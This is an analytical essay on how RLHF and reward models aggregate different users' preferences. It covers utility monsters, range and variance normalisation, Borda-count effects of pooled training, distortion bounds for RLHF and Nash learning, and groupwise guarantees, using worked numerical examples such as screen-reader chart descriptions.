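The utilitarian sum can give bad results even when every user is honest and nobody rigs the data. It puts no limit on how much one person's gain can count, so a large enough gain outweighs everyone else's losses. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) by imagining *utility monsters*, beings who gain enormously more from any sacrifice other people make than those people lose. Nozick thought a utilitarian would have to let everyone "be sacrificed in the monster's maw".

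*Negative Utility Monsters* (Chappell, 2021) separates the utility monster objection from two more familiar complaints, that utilitarianism is too demanding and that it violates people's rights. The monster is special because its interests outweigh everyone else's combined.

### Replies to Nozick

Parfit replied in 1984 that we can't imagine such a being, because if billions of people live on starvation rations so that the monster can have everything else, its life must be worth living millions of times more than the best life we know of. But the monster doesn't need a wonderful life, since only gains and losses affect which allocation has the highest sum. It only needs to gain more than other people from the next unit of whatever is being shared, and it could be worse off than everyone else throughout.

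Another reply is that, in practice, each extra unit of a resource adds less utility than the one before. Suppose 100 people, one of them the monster, share a resource. Each person's utility is the square root of their share, except that the monster's is ten times the square root. Total utility is highest when an extra unit would add the same utility for everyone, which happens when the monster has 100 times as much as each other person. The monster then gets about half of the resource, and the others each get about half of an equal share. This split is very unequal, but it leaves nobody with nothing.

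This reply doesn't apply to a choice between policies. If a developer mixes two policies, each user's average reward changes in proportion to the mixture, so every percentage point given to a user's favourite policy adds the same amount to that user's reward. A developer who maximises the sum will therefore choose one policy outright instead of a mixture.

Chappell thinks our intuitions about the utility monster are unreliable because we fail to imagine the numbers. We picture a creature that can only get somewhat happier, correctly judge that feeding everyone to it would be terrible, and mistake this for a judgement about the creature Nozick described. Imagining that it gains centuries of good life doesn't obviously help, because long life seems to have diminishing value too. Few people would give up fifty guaranteed extra years for an even chance of a hundred extra years or immediate death.

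Suffering is different because there is no plausible limit to how bad a very long period of it can be. So Chappell imagines a *negative* utility monster, an unkillable being in constant agony. A resource that would spare a human a week of mild suffering would spare this being a year of torture. If nobody owns the resources yet, giving them all to the monster seems right, even though one individual's interests then outweigh everyone else's.

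Chappell finds it less obvious that people should give up resources they already have, or even their lives, to relieve the monster, but still considers that conclusion defensible. Some people would accept utility monsters more generally. The online essay *Humans are utility monsters* argues that most people everywhere have always deferred to utility monsters in practice, but it does not count this in utilitarianism's favour.

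If we feel differently about the two monsters, Parfit's priority view probably explains why, since only the negative monster is badly off. Nozick's case then adds little to the general argument for that view. But the priority view also allows a kind of utility monster, as Chappell acknowledges, citing the philosopher Theron Pummer. As with the insatiable user, someone could be so badly off that the slightest relief to them justifies great harm to everyone else.

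The sum and maximin both clearly favor the negative monster. Suppose it has a wellbeing of −220, nine other people each have −200, and there are ten resources, each of which relieves 2 points of suffering for the monster or 1 for anyone else. Giving the monster everything raises it to −200 and relieves 20 points in total. Giving everyone one resource relieves 11 points and leaves the monster at −218. Both rules therefore give the monster everything, so anyone who would rather spread the benefits has to reject both.

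### One user against ninety-nine

Nozick's case can be restated with the rewards of ordinary users. Suppose a developer has two policies. *Common* gives 99 users a reward of 1 each and the hundredth user 0, while *Special* gives the 99 users 0 each and the hundredth 150.

The totals are 99 and 150, so the sum picks Special. Using Special with probability $q$ gives a total of $99 + 51q$, which is highest at $q = 1$, so allowing a mix doesn't change the result. The KL penalty keeps some probability on Common, but not much unless the penalty is strong. The average reward is 0.51 higher under Special, so if the reference policy gives the two equal chances, training at $\beta = 0.1$ makes Special 99.4% likely. Minimising the largest regret also picks Special, because the largest regret is 150 under Common and only 1 under Special.

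This may not be a mistake. The hundredth user might love ornate prose. Or Special might include a warning about a rare drug interaction, which mildly bores 99 users but keeps the hundredth out of hospital. In the second case, Chappell's argument applies and the sum seems right.

The developer can't tell from comparisons between answers which case it is, because a rise from 0 to 150 produces the same comparisons as a rise from −150 to 0. But in the first case, maximin uses Special only about 0.7% of the time, which gives everyone 0.99. In the second, it always uses Special, because the hundredth user's reward stays below the others' until Special is certain.

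### How consistent choices create a monster

A fitted reward model can produce a utility monster from ordinary behaviour, without the deliberate exaggeration discussed in the previous section, though its reward would be smaller than 150. The Bradley–Terry model equates reward gaps with log-odds, so the gap between two options grows quickly as a user's choices between them approach perfect consistency.

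| How often the user picks the option | Fitted gap |
|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.41 |
| 99% | 4.60 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 |
| Always | No finite value |

One user who picks Special 99% of the time outweighs eleven who pick Common 60% of the time. That user even outweighs 99 people who each pick Common 51% of the time, because 99 gaps of 0.04 add up to only 3.96.

The sum then treats consistency as intensity, although comparisons can't separate the two. That is fine if the 99 hardly care, but the consistent user might just pick the answer with British spelling out of habit. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a reward model is a proxy and not an absolute measurement. This matters much more when several reward models are added together.

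A user who never wavers causes a further problem. If someone makes the same choice $n$ times, the training loss for a fitted gap $g$ is

$$n \log(1+e^{-g})$$

which keeps falling as $g$ grows, so the best fit is infinite. Developers prevent this by regularising, which means adding a penalty for large values. With a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}g^2$, the best gap satisfies

$$\frac{n}{1+e^{g}} = \lambda g$$

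For 20 identical choices, the solution is 2.13 at $\lambda = 1$, 3.91 at $\lambda = 0.1$ and 5.83 at $\lambda = 0.01$. For 200 identical choices at $\lambda = 1$, it is again 3.91. So a user's weight in the sum depends on $\lambda$, which the developer probably chose for other reasons, and on how many questions the user happened to answer.

This is a practical concern. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a common failure of reward models, in which fitted probabilities drift towards 1, and uses a penalty to slow the growth of the score gap at high confidence. Such penalties keep score gaps reasonable, but they don't measure how much anyone cares.

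Data from honest users can also support a utility monster only up to a certain size. To outweigh 99 users who pick Common 60% of the time, a single user would need a reward gap of about 40, which means picking their less preferred option only once in more than $10^{17}$ choices. Nobody could observe so low a rate, so a fitted gap of 40 would be an artefact of the fitting procedure.

Pooling everyone's comparisons into one reward model has the opposite effect. With 99 users at 51% for Common and one at 99% for Special, Common wins 50.5% of the comparisons, so the model favours it. Aouad and colleagues show that when the differences between answers' features follow a normal distribution, pooled training in effect weights each user by the variance of their choices, so users who almost always choose the same way have almost no influence. In their example, 70% of users have a gap of 1 in favour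 of an option and 30% have a gap against it. The pooled model favours the option however large the minority's gap becomes.

Aouad and colleagues regard this as a bias because they think the most consistent users are those who care most or know most. If consistency came mainly from attention or habit, discounting it would be less of a loss.

### Whether utilities can be compared at all

One objection to the discussion so far is that the sizes of different users' gains can't be meaningfully compared, because a utility function that only represents someone's choices has an arbitrary unit. The philosophy paper *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* gives the example of Alice, who is choosing between coffee and tea, and Bob, who is choosing between beer and vodka. Their utility functions give no meaning to the claim that the difference in utility between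 Alice's options is twice the difference between Bob's. On this view, it is also meaningless to say that one user gains 150 times as much as another, and the idea of a utility monster is confused.

This is right about utility functions taken on their own, but it doesn't help someone who wants to use the sum. If the 150 and the 1 are not comparable, then neither are the totals of 150 and 99. A developer who adds learned rewards has made the comparison anyway. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) describes an approach in economics that makes the comparison explicit, in which the weights an observer uses to add up people's utilities show the rate at which the observer trades one person's gains for another's. For learned rewards, equal changes in log-odds usually count as equal gains. A utility monster is a user whose gains are very large at the rate the developer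 has adopted, and it is reasonable to ask the developer to defend that rate.

One defence would be empirical. The Happier Lives Institute's *The Comparability of Subjective Scales* argues that the scales people use to report their wellbeing are probably comparable from one person to another. *PEBS* (2026) starts from the observation that people who score chatbot answers from 0 to 100 use the scale differently. Some compress it, some stretch it, and some start from a different baseline. To correct for this, it estimates each rater's calibration by partial pooling, which relies more on the whole group when an individual has given few ratings. The two works don't necessarily conflict, since people might use a life-satisfaction scale similarly but differ in how they score chatbot answers. Neither work shows that log-odds have a common unit.

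The alternative is to choose a rate on moral grounds. The economist Lionel Robbins wrote in 1938 that treating people as equally capable of satisfaction rests on "ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". Karni and Weymark similarly argue that even if some people have a greater capacity for wellbeing, a social observer may decide that this should not count.

### Giving every user the same range

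The simplest way to apply that principle is to rescale each user's rewards so that their worst policy scores 0 and their best scores 1:

$$\tilde u_i(\pi) = \frac{u_i(\pi) - \min_{\pi'} u_i(\pi')}{\max_{\pi'} u_i(\pi') - \min_{\pi'} u_i(\pi')}$$

Adding up these scores is called *relative utilitarianism*. Each score can be read as a probability in a gamble. Ana's rewards were 9 for the brief mortgage answer, 5 for the explained one and 4 for the padded one, so the explained answer scores 0.2. If her rewards obey expected utility theory, she is indifferent between the explained answer for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of the brief one and an 80% chance of the padded one.

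Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, proved that this is the only rule that satisfies a set of weakened versions of Arrow's axioms for social choice. Karni and Weymark reach it from Harsanyi's theorem, which supports a weighted sum but leaves the weights open. They add an impartiality condition. Suppose Ana prefers one gamble and Ben another, everyone else is indifferent, and the difference in normalised score is the same size $d$ for both. Society must then be indifferent too. In a weighted sum, this means that

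$$w_{\text{Ana}}\,d - w_{\text{Ben}}\,d = 0$$

so the two weights are equal. The same argument works for any pair of users, provided that each user has some pair of gambles that matters to them alone. As Karni and Weymark say openly, the condition is only convincing if normalised scores are the right measure of how much someone cares, and they regard that as a moral judgement.

Relative utilitarianism handles the utility monster by rescaling the hundredth user's gain of 150 to 1, so Common wins by 99 to 1. But it also rescales every other gain to 1, however small. When there are only two policies, each user who isn't indifferent gives 1 to one policy and 0 to the other, so the normalised sum is just a majority vote.

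Suppose 60 users find metric conversions in recipes slightly untidy and choose the version without them 51% of the time. The other 40 can't follow a recipe without the conversions and choose the version with them 99% of the time. The raw reward gaps total 2.4 against the conversions and 184 in favour. After normalisation, the conversions lose by 60 to 40. This seems at least as bad as giving in to a utility monster, and much more likely to happen.

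### Dividing by the spread instead

*Statistical normalization methods* argues against range normalization because it looks only at a person's best and worst options. The paper discusses the method mainly as a way to weigh moral theories, using a character called Sophie. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she could save her family by lying. Giving both theories the same range makes the lie as bad under the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are under the first, so the second theory prevails despite her 1% confidence in it, and she must tell the truth.

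Something similar can happen with users. Suppose there are ten policies. One user gives five of them a reward of 1 and the rest 0. Another gives one policy 1, one policy 0, and the other eight 0.5. Both users' rewards have a range of 1, but the first user has something at stake in many more of the choices between policies.

Variance normalisation divides each user's rewards by their standard deviation, which is 0.50 for the first user and 0.22 for the second. The first user's likes and dislikes are then 2 units apart, while the second user's best and worst policies are 4.5 units apart. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that multiplying rewards by $c$ multiplies their variance by $c^2$, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels the multiplier. Engineers commonly normalise reward models to remove differences in scale.

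*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* offers two arguments, one of them geometric, that normalizing by variance gives every user an equal say. A user's rewards for $n$ policies can be treated as a point in $n$-dimensional space. An indifferent user has the same reward for every policy, so all indifferent users lie on one line. A user's distance from that line measures how far they are from indifference. Ordinary straight-line distance is proportional to the standard deviation, while measuring distance by the largest difference on any one policy gives half the range.

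The other argument is based on voting power, meaning how much a user gains on average from being given slightly more weight, if we know nothing about what other people want. The chance that the extra weight changes the choice between two policies is proportional to the gap between the user's rewards for them, and so is the benefit if it does. The expected benefit is therefore proportional to the gap squared, and adding up the squared gaps over all pairs of policies gives a multiple of the variance of the user's rewards.

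These arguments make variance a better choice than range if the aim is to give each person equal influence, but they don't show that people with little at stake should have equal influence. With two policies, dividing by the standard deviation gives every user who has a preference a gap of 2, so the recipe conversions again lose by 60 to 40.

### How an unwanted option changes the result

Both kinds of normalisation depend on which policies are on the list. We can add a fourth policy to the mortgage example, *Refusal*, which declines to answer. It gives Ana −1, Ben −2 and Cleo 1, which is also what Cleo gets from a brief answer she can't understand. All three users like every other policy at least as much as Refusal, and no sensible rule would pick it.

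| Rule | Brief, Explained and Padded | With Refusal added |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Brief (18 to 14) | Brief (18 to 14) |
| Sum after range normalisation | Brief (2.00 to 1.45) | Explained (2.30 to 2.00) |
| Sum after variance normalisation | Brief, ahead by 1.50 | Explained, ahead by 0.05 |

Refusal doubles Ana's range from 5 to 10, so her loss of 4 points when the policy changes from Brief to Explained now counts as 0.4 instead of 0.8. Ben's loss shrinks from 0.75 to 0.3. Cleo's range stays the same, so her gain still counts as 1. The new result may well be better here, but only by accident.

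Arrow's condition of *independence of irrelevant alternatives* rules out such reversals, because it requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens defend violating it. They quote an argument that if preferences are all we have to go on, we can learn how strongly someone prefers one option to another only by comparing both with further options. The argument has some merit, since a preference for Brief over Explained does look weaker beside a strong aversion to Refusal. But violating the condition gives whoever writes the list of policies some control over the outcome.

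More ingenious normalisations don't seem to offer a way out. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post, states that no normalisation can satisfy independence, or be immune to lying, unless it either makes one person a dictator or sometimes picks an option when another is better for everyone. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020), which applied variance normalisation to agents that weigh several ethical theories, also found a case that violates independence. (Multiplying gains, as the Nash product does, makes each user's unit irrelevant without any normalisation.)

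A developer could instead fix the list in advance. *Statistical normalization methods* distinguishes *narrow* normalisation, which uses only the options in the current decision, from *broad* normalisation, which uses every option that might come up. Narrow normalisation can go round in circles. Suppose ten users have these rewards for three policies:

| Policy | Four users | Three users | Three users | Sum |
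|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11 |

If the developer compares two policies at a time and renormalises the rewards for each pair, each comparison is a majority vote. Y beats X by 7 to 3, Z beats Y by 7 to 3, and X beats Z by 6 to 4. A developer who tested each new version against the current one could replace X with Y, Y with Z and Z with X, and each replacement would have the higher normalised sum.

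The reinforcement-learning method GRPO already standardises rewards within groups of answers to the same prompt, according to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). *DARC* (2026) does something similar when it combines several reward models, using scaling constants that depend on every candidate answer to the prompt. This is harmless if the developer adds up users' rewards first and standardises the total. But if the developer standardises each user's rewards first, users with no real preference can have as much influence as users with strong ones. Rewards of 2.00, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.01 for four answers may differ only because of noise in the reward model, but after standardising they count exactly as much as rewards of 0, 0, 10 and 10.

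Broad normalisation avoids the circles, but it requires every user's reward for a long list of options, and real users judge only a few. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proves that normalising each voter separately can then override even unanimous preferences. Suppose everyone would score four answers 10, 6, 5 and 0, but Ana judges only the first two and Ben only the last two. Range normalisation turns each person's two scores into 1 and 0. The third answer now scores higher than the second, although everyone prefers the second. The paper concludes that the system has to set voters' scales jointly, not separately. A reward model for each user could fill in the missing scores, but only if its guesses about unseen answers were reliable.

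Broad normalisation can also preserve the recipe conversions if the list is suitable. Suppose the list includes a refusal to give any recipe, which every user ranks 5 units below the worse of the two versions. The range is then 5.04 for the 60 users who dislike the conversions and 9.60 for the 40 who need them. The normalised gaps add up to about 0.5 against the conversions and 19 in favour, so the conversions stay. This works because the refusal is about equally bad for everyone, which gives the users a common unit. But the developer can't know this without already being able to compare different users' losses.

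## When many mild preferences override a few strong ones

A utilitarian sum can let many people with almost nothing at stake outweigh a few who lose a lot. This is the reverse of a utility monster, which wins because one user's gain is enormous. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. Rescuing him now means switching off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has another hour to run. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Scanlon thought we should rescue him now, however many people are watching.

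Suppose that waiting lowers Jones's reward by 1,000 and that the interruption would lower each viewer's by 0.01. Maximizing the sum then means leaving him where he is if more than 100,000 people are watching. Scanlon's own theory, contractualism, compares people's objections one at a time. No single viewer has an objection nearly as serious as Jones's, and viewers can't add their objections together.

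Not everyone shares the intuition. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, suspected that some Harvard philosophers might switch off the transmitter but doubted that most people would agree. An article on Politika compares the example with one where numbers do seem to count. Three people are stranded on two islands as the water rises, and a rescuer has time to reach only one island. Most people would go to the island with two people. That choice is hard to explain with a rule that never adds up different people's claims, even though Jones's case is a problem for rules that always do.

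### The arithmetic of override

Suppose a change gives $n_+$ users a gain of $g$ each and costs $n_-$ users $\ell$ each. The sum favours the change whenever

$$n_+\,g > n_-\,\ell$$

For example, a chatbot adds a written description to every chart it draws, and its developer is considering removing the descriptions. Ninety users would find the answers slightly tidier and gain 1 each. The other ten use screen readers, which read text aloud, and can't use the charts without the descriptions. If those ten lose 8 each, removing the descriptions increases the total reward, because the gain of 90 exceeds the loss of 80. Removal decreases the total if they lose 50 each, since the loss is then 500.

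The sum therefore protects a minority if the minority's losses are large enough and the developer knows how large they are. Ordinary preference training does not provide that knowledge. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a user who gains 1 from the answer without a description chooses it 73.1% of the time. A user who loses 8 or 50 almost never chooses it, so their choices barely distinguish the two losses.

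| | The ten lose 8 each | The ten lose 50 each |
|---|---|---|
| Average change in reward | +0.10 | −4.10 |
| Ninety users choose to drop | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Ten users choose to drop | 0.03% | Practically never |
| Pooled comparisons won by dropping | 65.80% | 65.80% |
| Reward gap fitted to the pool | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| A true sum picks | Drop | Keep |
| Pooled training picks | Drop | Drop |

The pooled percentages differ by about three thousandths of a percentage point, and a developer would need more than a billion comparisons to detect that difference reliably. Once people choose the same way every time, the developer can learn almost nothing more from their choices about how much they care. In this example, pooled training would keep the descriptions only if the ninety users gained less than 0.22 each, a threshold that is practically the same whether the ten lose 8 or 50.

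Policy training then makes the error worse. If the reference policy is equally likely to include or omit a description, a fitted gap of 0.65 makes the trained policy omit it 99.9% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$. Halpern and colleagues warn more generally that policy optimisation can magnify aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a pooled reward model learns when users disagree. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the person is, what instructions they were following, or what day it was.

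Their example is a chatbot that helps American high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they like being told about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly and seriously harms the students who needed the information. Suppose reading about the grant lowers the reward by 1 for 80% of students and raises it by 50 for the other 20%. Mentioning the grant then raises the average reward by 9.2, but four out of five comparisons favor leaving it out.

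Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, a pooled reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that a randomly chosen user prefers it to another answer:

$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a \succ b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of answers. They also show that this amounts to replacing each user's reward for an answer with its percentile among all the answers, then averaging the percentiles. A user's favourite answer scores near the top whether their reward for it is 1 or 50.

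With only two answers, this is a majority vote. With more, the result depends on which other answers people compare. Suppose the developer adds answers that mention the Pell Grant only within long lists of aid programmes. The richer students like these even less than a brief mention of the grant, while the poorer students rank them between the brief mention and the answer that omits the grant. If we ignore comparisons of an answer with itself, which don't affect the ranking, the answer that omits the grant scores 0.80 however many lists there are. The brief mention scores 0.20 with no lists, 0.73 with two and 0.84 with four, so adding four answers that nobody ranks first is enough to make it win.

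The next example illustrates another of the paper's results. The users always choose the answer they like better. The majority and the average agree about every pair of answers, but the Borda count still picks the wrong one because of the other answers being compared.

| Answer | 60 users | 40 users | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 0.70 |
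| C | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.20 |

Answer B wins because everyone ranks it above C. That gives it more points than A gets from the 60 users who strongly favour it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that pooled training does rank answers by their average reward when users' deviations from the average are independent from one answer to the next and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every answer. These conditions fit random noise in people's judgement better than they fit the Pell Grant example, where the deviations for one answer are large and lopsided. Siththaranjan and colleagues aren't sure that extreme preferences should always count in full, since catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous too.

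Their remedy is to fit a distribution of scores to each answer instead of one number. They tested it on a dataset in which some people had been asked to choose the more helpful answer and others the more harmless one, without telling the reward model who had been asked which. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful answer higher for 25.1% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behaviour. Their model could rate each answer by a score near the bottom of that answer's distribution, which penalises answers that people disagree about. The best version cut the rate to 13.4%, but accuracy at predicting which answer people found more helpful fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

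This could help the screen-reader users, because an answer that some people badly dislike would tend to have a wide distribution. The method still learns from anonymous choices, though, so it can show that users disagree about the chart descriptions but not whether the ten lose 8 or 50.

### How far training can miss the best average

When the ten lose 8 each, a developer who knows everyone's rewards and maximises the sum will still drop the descriptions. If that is wrong, the problem is the choice to maximise the sum. When they lose 50 each, maximising the sum would give the better result, but training fails to do so. Research on *distortion* measures only this second kind of failure. Distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average reward any available policy could achieve to the average reward a training method delivers.

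In the chart example, training can have a perfect ratio of 1 on this measure even though it leaves ten people without usable charts. Each user's less preferred option counts as zero. If the ten lose 50 each when the descriptions are dropped, dropping them gives an average reward of 0.9 and keeping them gives 5, so training falls short by a factor of 5.6. If the ten lose 8 each, dropping the descriptions gives 0.9 and keeping them gives 0.8, so the ratio is 1.

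Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, proved the main results. They put every user's rewards between 0 and 1 and assume that all users choose with the same consistency, written here as $\eta$. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\eta) = \frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

This is 1.08 at $\eta = 1$, 2.53 at $\eta = 5$ and 5.00 at $\eta = 10$. The worst case gets worse as users choose more consistently, because their choices then contain less information about how much they care.

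The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. In an example with $\eta = 10$, 4.76% of users get a reward of 1 from one special answer and nothing from any other. The remaining users get 0.01 from every answer except the special one, which gives them nothing. The minority almost always picks the special answer, and the majority picks it 47.5% of the time, so overall it wins exactly half its comparisons. Every other pair of answers is also tied, so the comparisons don't reveal which answer is special, even though its average reward is 0.0476, five times the 0.0095 of the others. When there are many answers, a method that has to guess will almost always miss the special one.

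If each person makes several comparisons, a method might be able to identify the special answer from the fact that the same people keep choosing it. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any method that gives little weight to an answer that loses to every other answer head to head. Most voting rules that people consider reasonable, including the Borda count, have this property.

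One method achieves the limit exactly. *Nash learning from human feedback* skips the reward model and treats training as a game between two policies, in which each tries to produce the answer that people are more likely to prefer. It looks for a policy that no other available policy can beat on average. The proof that this works is short. For any two answers with rewards $u(x)$ and $u(y)$ between 0 and 1, the probability of choosing $x$ satisfies

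$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac{1}{2} \le \eta\left(L\,u(x) - m\,u(y)\right), \qquad L = \tfrac{1}{4}, \quad m = \frac{1}{\eta}\left(\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}} - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

Let $x$ come from the Nash policy and $y$ from the policy with the best average reward. The Nash policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the average of the left side is at least zero. The Nash policy's average reward is therefore at least $m/L$ of the best possible, and $L/m$ equals $D(\eta)$.

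This guarantee doesn't help the screen-reader users. With two options, dropping the descriptions wins 65.8% of the comparisons, so Nash learning without a KL penalty always drops them. Nash learning is the best possible method by this standard only because every method that learns from such comparisons can fail on some population.

### How bad RLHF is

Without a constraint keeping the policy close to the reference policy, RLHF has a distortion of at most $D(\eta)^2$ and, for large $\eta$, at least about $\eta$, which is roughly twice the best possible. Gölz and colleagues also found that limiting how far the policy may move can make the distortion exponentially worse.

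For example, suppose that $\eta = 10$ and there are three answers, A, B and C. Of every thousand users, 999 get a reward of 0.1 from A, 0 from B and 1 from C. The last user gets 1 from B and 0 from A and C. Suppose also that C appears in the training comparisons 2,000 times as often as A or B. The fitted rewards of A and B then depend almost entirely on how often each beats C. B wins about 0.10% of the time and A only 0.06%, because one user in a thousand nearly always picks B. So B gets a higher fitted reward than A.

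This wouldn't matter if the policy could choose C, which everyone but that one user likes best. But suppose the reference policy almost never produces C and splits its answers evenly between A and B. The limit on how far the policy can move then prevents it from choosing C, and training puts nearly all the probability on B. The average reward is about 0.001, whereas choosing A would have given 0.1.

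Here a single user overrides 999 others, which reverses the usual pattern. The reward model has too little information about the one comparison that matters, and its mistake could favour either side.

Gölz and colleagues left open whether RLHF does this badly when the training comparisons come from the reference policy itself. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues have since largely answered this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*. They analysed a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the fitted rewards can be, and found that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the training answers and the reference policy's answers. In a representative case, distortion is of order $\eta B$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $B$ is an upper limit on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probabilities in the two distributions. A thousandfold mismatch gives a $B$ of only about 7.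 With no mismatch, distortion is of order $\eta$, which is the best possible apart from a constant factor.

The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* says that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences". That is a fair conclusion about average reward, and it gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons of answers that the model itself would produce. But a model trained on such comparisons can still drop the chart descriptions. If the reference policy includes them half the time and people compare its own answers, the comparisons match the policy, yet training still picks answers without descriptions, which have the lower average reward.

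Distortion is also hard to interpret as a measure of harm, because a ratio depends on where zero is set. If every answer in the example with A, B and C were worth 1 more to every user, the ratio between A and B would fall from about 100 to 1.1, even though each user would gain or lose just as much as before from switching between answers.

### The sign estimator

The worst cases for distortion need lopsided preferences. Aouad and colleagues show that the problem disappears if preferences are symmetric, meaning that for every user who likes an answer more than average, another likes it less than average by the same amount. The answer with the higher average reward then wins more than half of the comparisons.

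The *sign estimator* relies on this. Standard training is designed to match the percentage of people who choose each answer, whereas the sign estimator is designed only to get the winner of each pair right. It replaces the usual loss with one that counts misclassified choices, and it doesn't require a record of who made which comparison.

Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini estimated each simulated person's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, covering 43,834 pairs. The sign estimator reduced disagreement with the population's true average preference from about 12% of pairs to 8%. It also beat the clustering method from MaxMin-RLHF with two, three or five groups, even though that method records who made each choice. The simulated preferences weren't perfectly symmetric,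 so the sign estimator can tolerate some departure from its symmetry assumption.

The estimator fails on the chart example because the preferences there aren't symmetric. When the ten lose 50, the average change is −4.1, which puts ninety users 5.1 above it and ten users 45.9 below. Symmetry would require another ten users who gain about 42 from dropping the descriptions, but no such users exist. The estimator goes by the 65.8% and picks the wrong winner. The median rule for discouraging dishonest reports fails on skewed preferences in much the same way. Preferences are almost always skewed when a minority has a special need, because nobody else has an equally strong need for the opposite.

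### Guarantees for each group

A guarantee about the population's average allows some groups to do very badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion guarantee to every group at once. The developer must list the groups, which may overlap, in advance. The system must know which groups each user belongs to, both in training and when it answers.

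The method keeps a separate policy and weight for each group. It answers a user with a weighted mixture of the policies for that user's groups, and it updates those policies after each comparison. With enough data, no fixed policy is much more popular with any group than the policy the method produces. The limit $D(\eta)$ then applies to each group separately, measured against the best fixed policy for that group. If the members of a group share a favourite answer and the KL limit allows it, the distortion approaches 1.

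Brodkey and colleagues tested the method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, grouping people by characteristics such as age, gender and coffee expertise. They used the ratings to simulate one comparison per person for training. The next table shows the average distortion for the worst-off group in this test and in a second one, which used simulated people's ratings of answers to "Why is the sky blue?". Lower distortion is better.

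| Method | Coffee | Sky question |
|---|---|---|
| Policy that depends on groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Same method with one policy for everyone | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Choosing at random, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, both methods that served everyone the same way raised the average reward of the whole population but lowered it for several groups. The worst-off group would have done better if everyone had received a random coffee. Random choice did much worse on the sky question, partly because two of the six answers were false.

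These tests are small, and the researchers had looked at some of the coffee data before choosing the groups. Still, the tests use real ratings instead of invented rewards, and they show a shared policy making some groups worse off while the average improves.

For the chart descriptions, this approach solves the problem completely. If the system can identify screen reader users, it can include descriptions only for them, so the developer doesn't have to weigh tidiness against access. But Brodkey and colleagues prove that the limit can't improve unless the groups carry information about people's preferences. A group one-tenth as common also needs about ten times as many comparisons from the whole population to reach the same accuracy.

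### Replies on behalf of the sum

If everyone has to share one policy, utilitarians can still defend adding up small gains, and a common argument is that people take turns being in the minority. Suppose the developer makes ten changes to a chatbot with 100 users. Each change lowers the reward of a different ten users by 8 and raises the reward of the other ninety by 1. After all ten changes, each user has gained 9 and lost 8, so everyone is better off by 1. If the developer had rejected each change to protect the ten users it hurt, all 100 would be worse off.

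This argument is strong when the losers differ from one change to the next, but it holds only approximately if chance decides who loses. After 1,000 changes that each harm a random tenth of users, about 11% of users would still be worse off overall. After 10,000 changes, about one in 10,000 would be.

The argument fails when the same ten people lose every time. Ten changes would then give each of the other ninety users 10 and take 80 from each of the ten. The total gain is 100, the same as when users took turns losing, so the two situations are equally good by that measure. Taste in jokes may vary enough from one question to the next for losses to even out, but a user who is blind, poor or speaks a minority language remains so across questions.

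A utilitarian might answer that someone who didn't know which group they would be in would still accept the changes, because a 90% chance of gaining 1 outweighs a 10% chance of losing 8. Harsanyi defended the sum partly in this way. This is a reason to think the sum is impartial, but the ten users know they need the descriptions, and nobody compensates them for their loss.

Another reply is that refusing to add up gains also harms people, and often more of them. A gain that looks trivial can be a small chance of a large benefit. Suppose a change to a chatbot's medical answers lowers each user's risk of overlooking an urgent symptom by one in 100,000. Nobody would notice this, but among a million users it prevents ten such mistakes. Refusing to add up losses does similar harm. If we look only at the largest individual loss, we will protect one user from losing 8 by making ninety others lose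 7 each, which is hard to defend.

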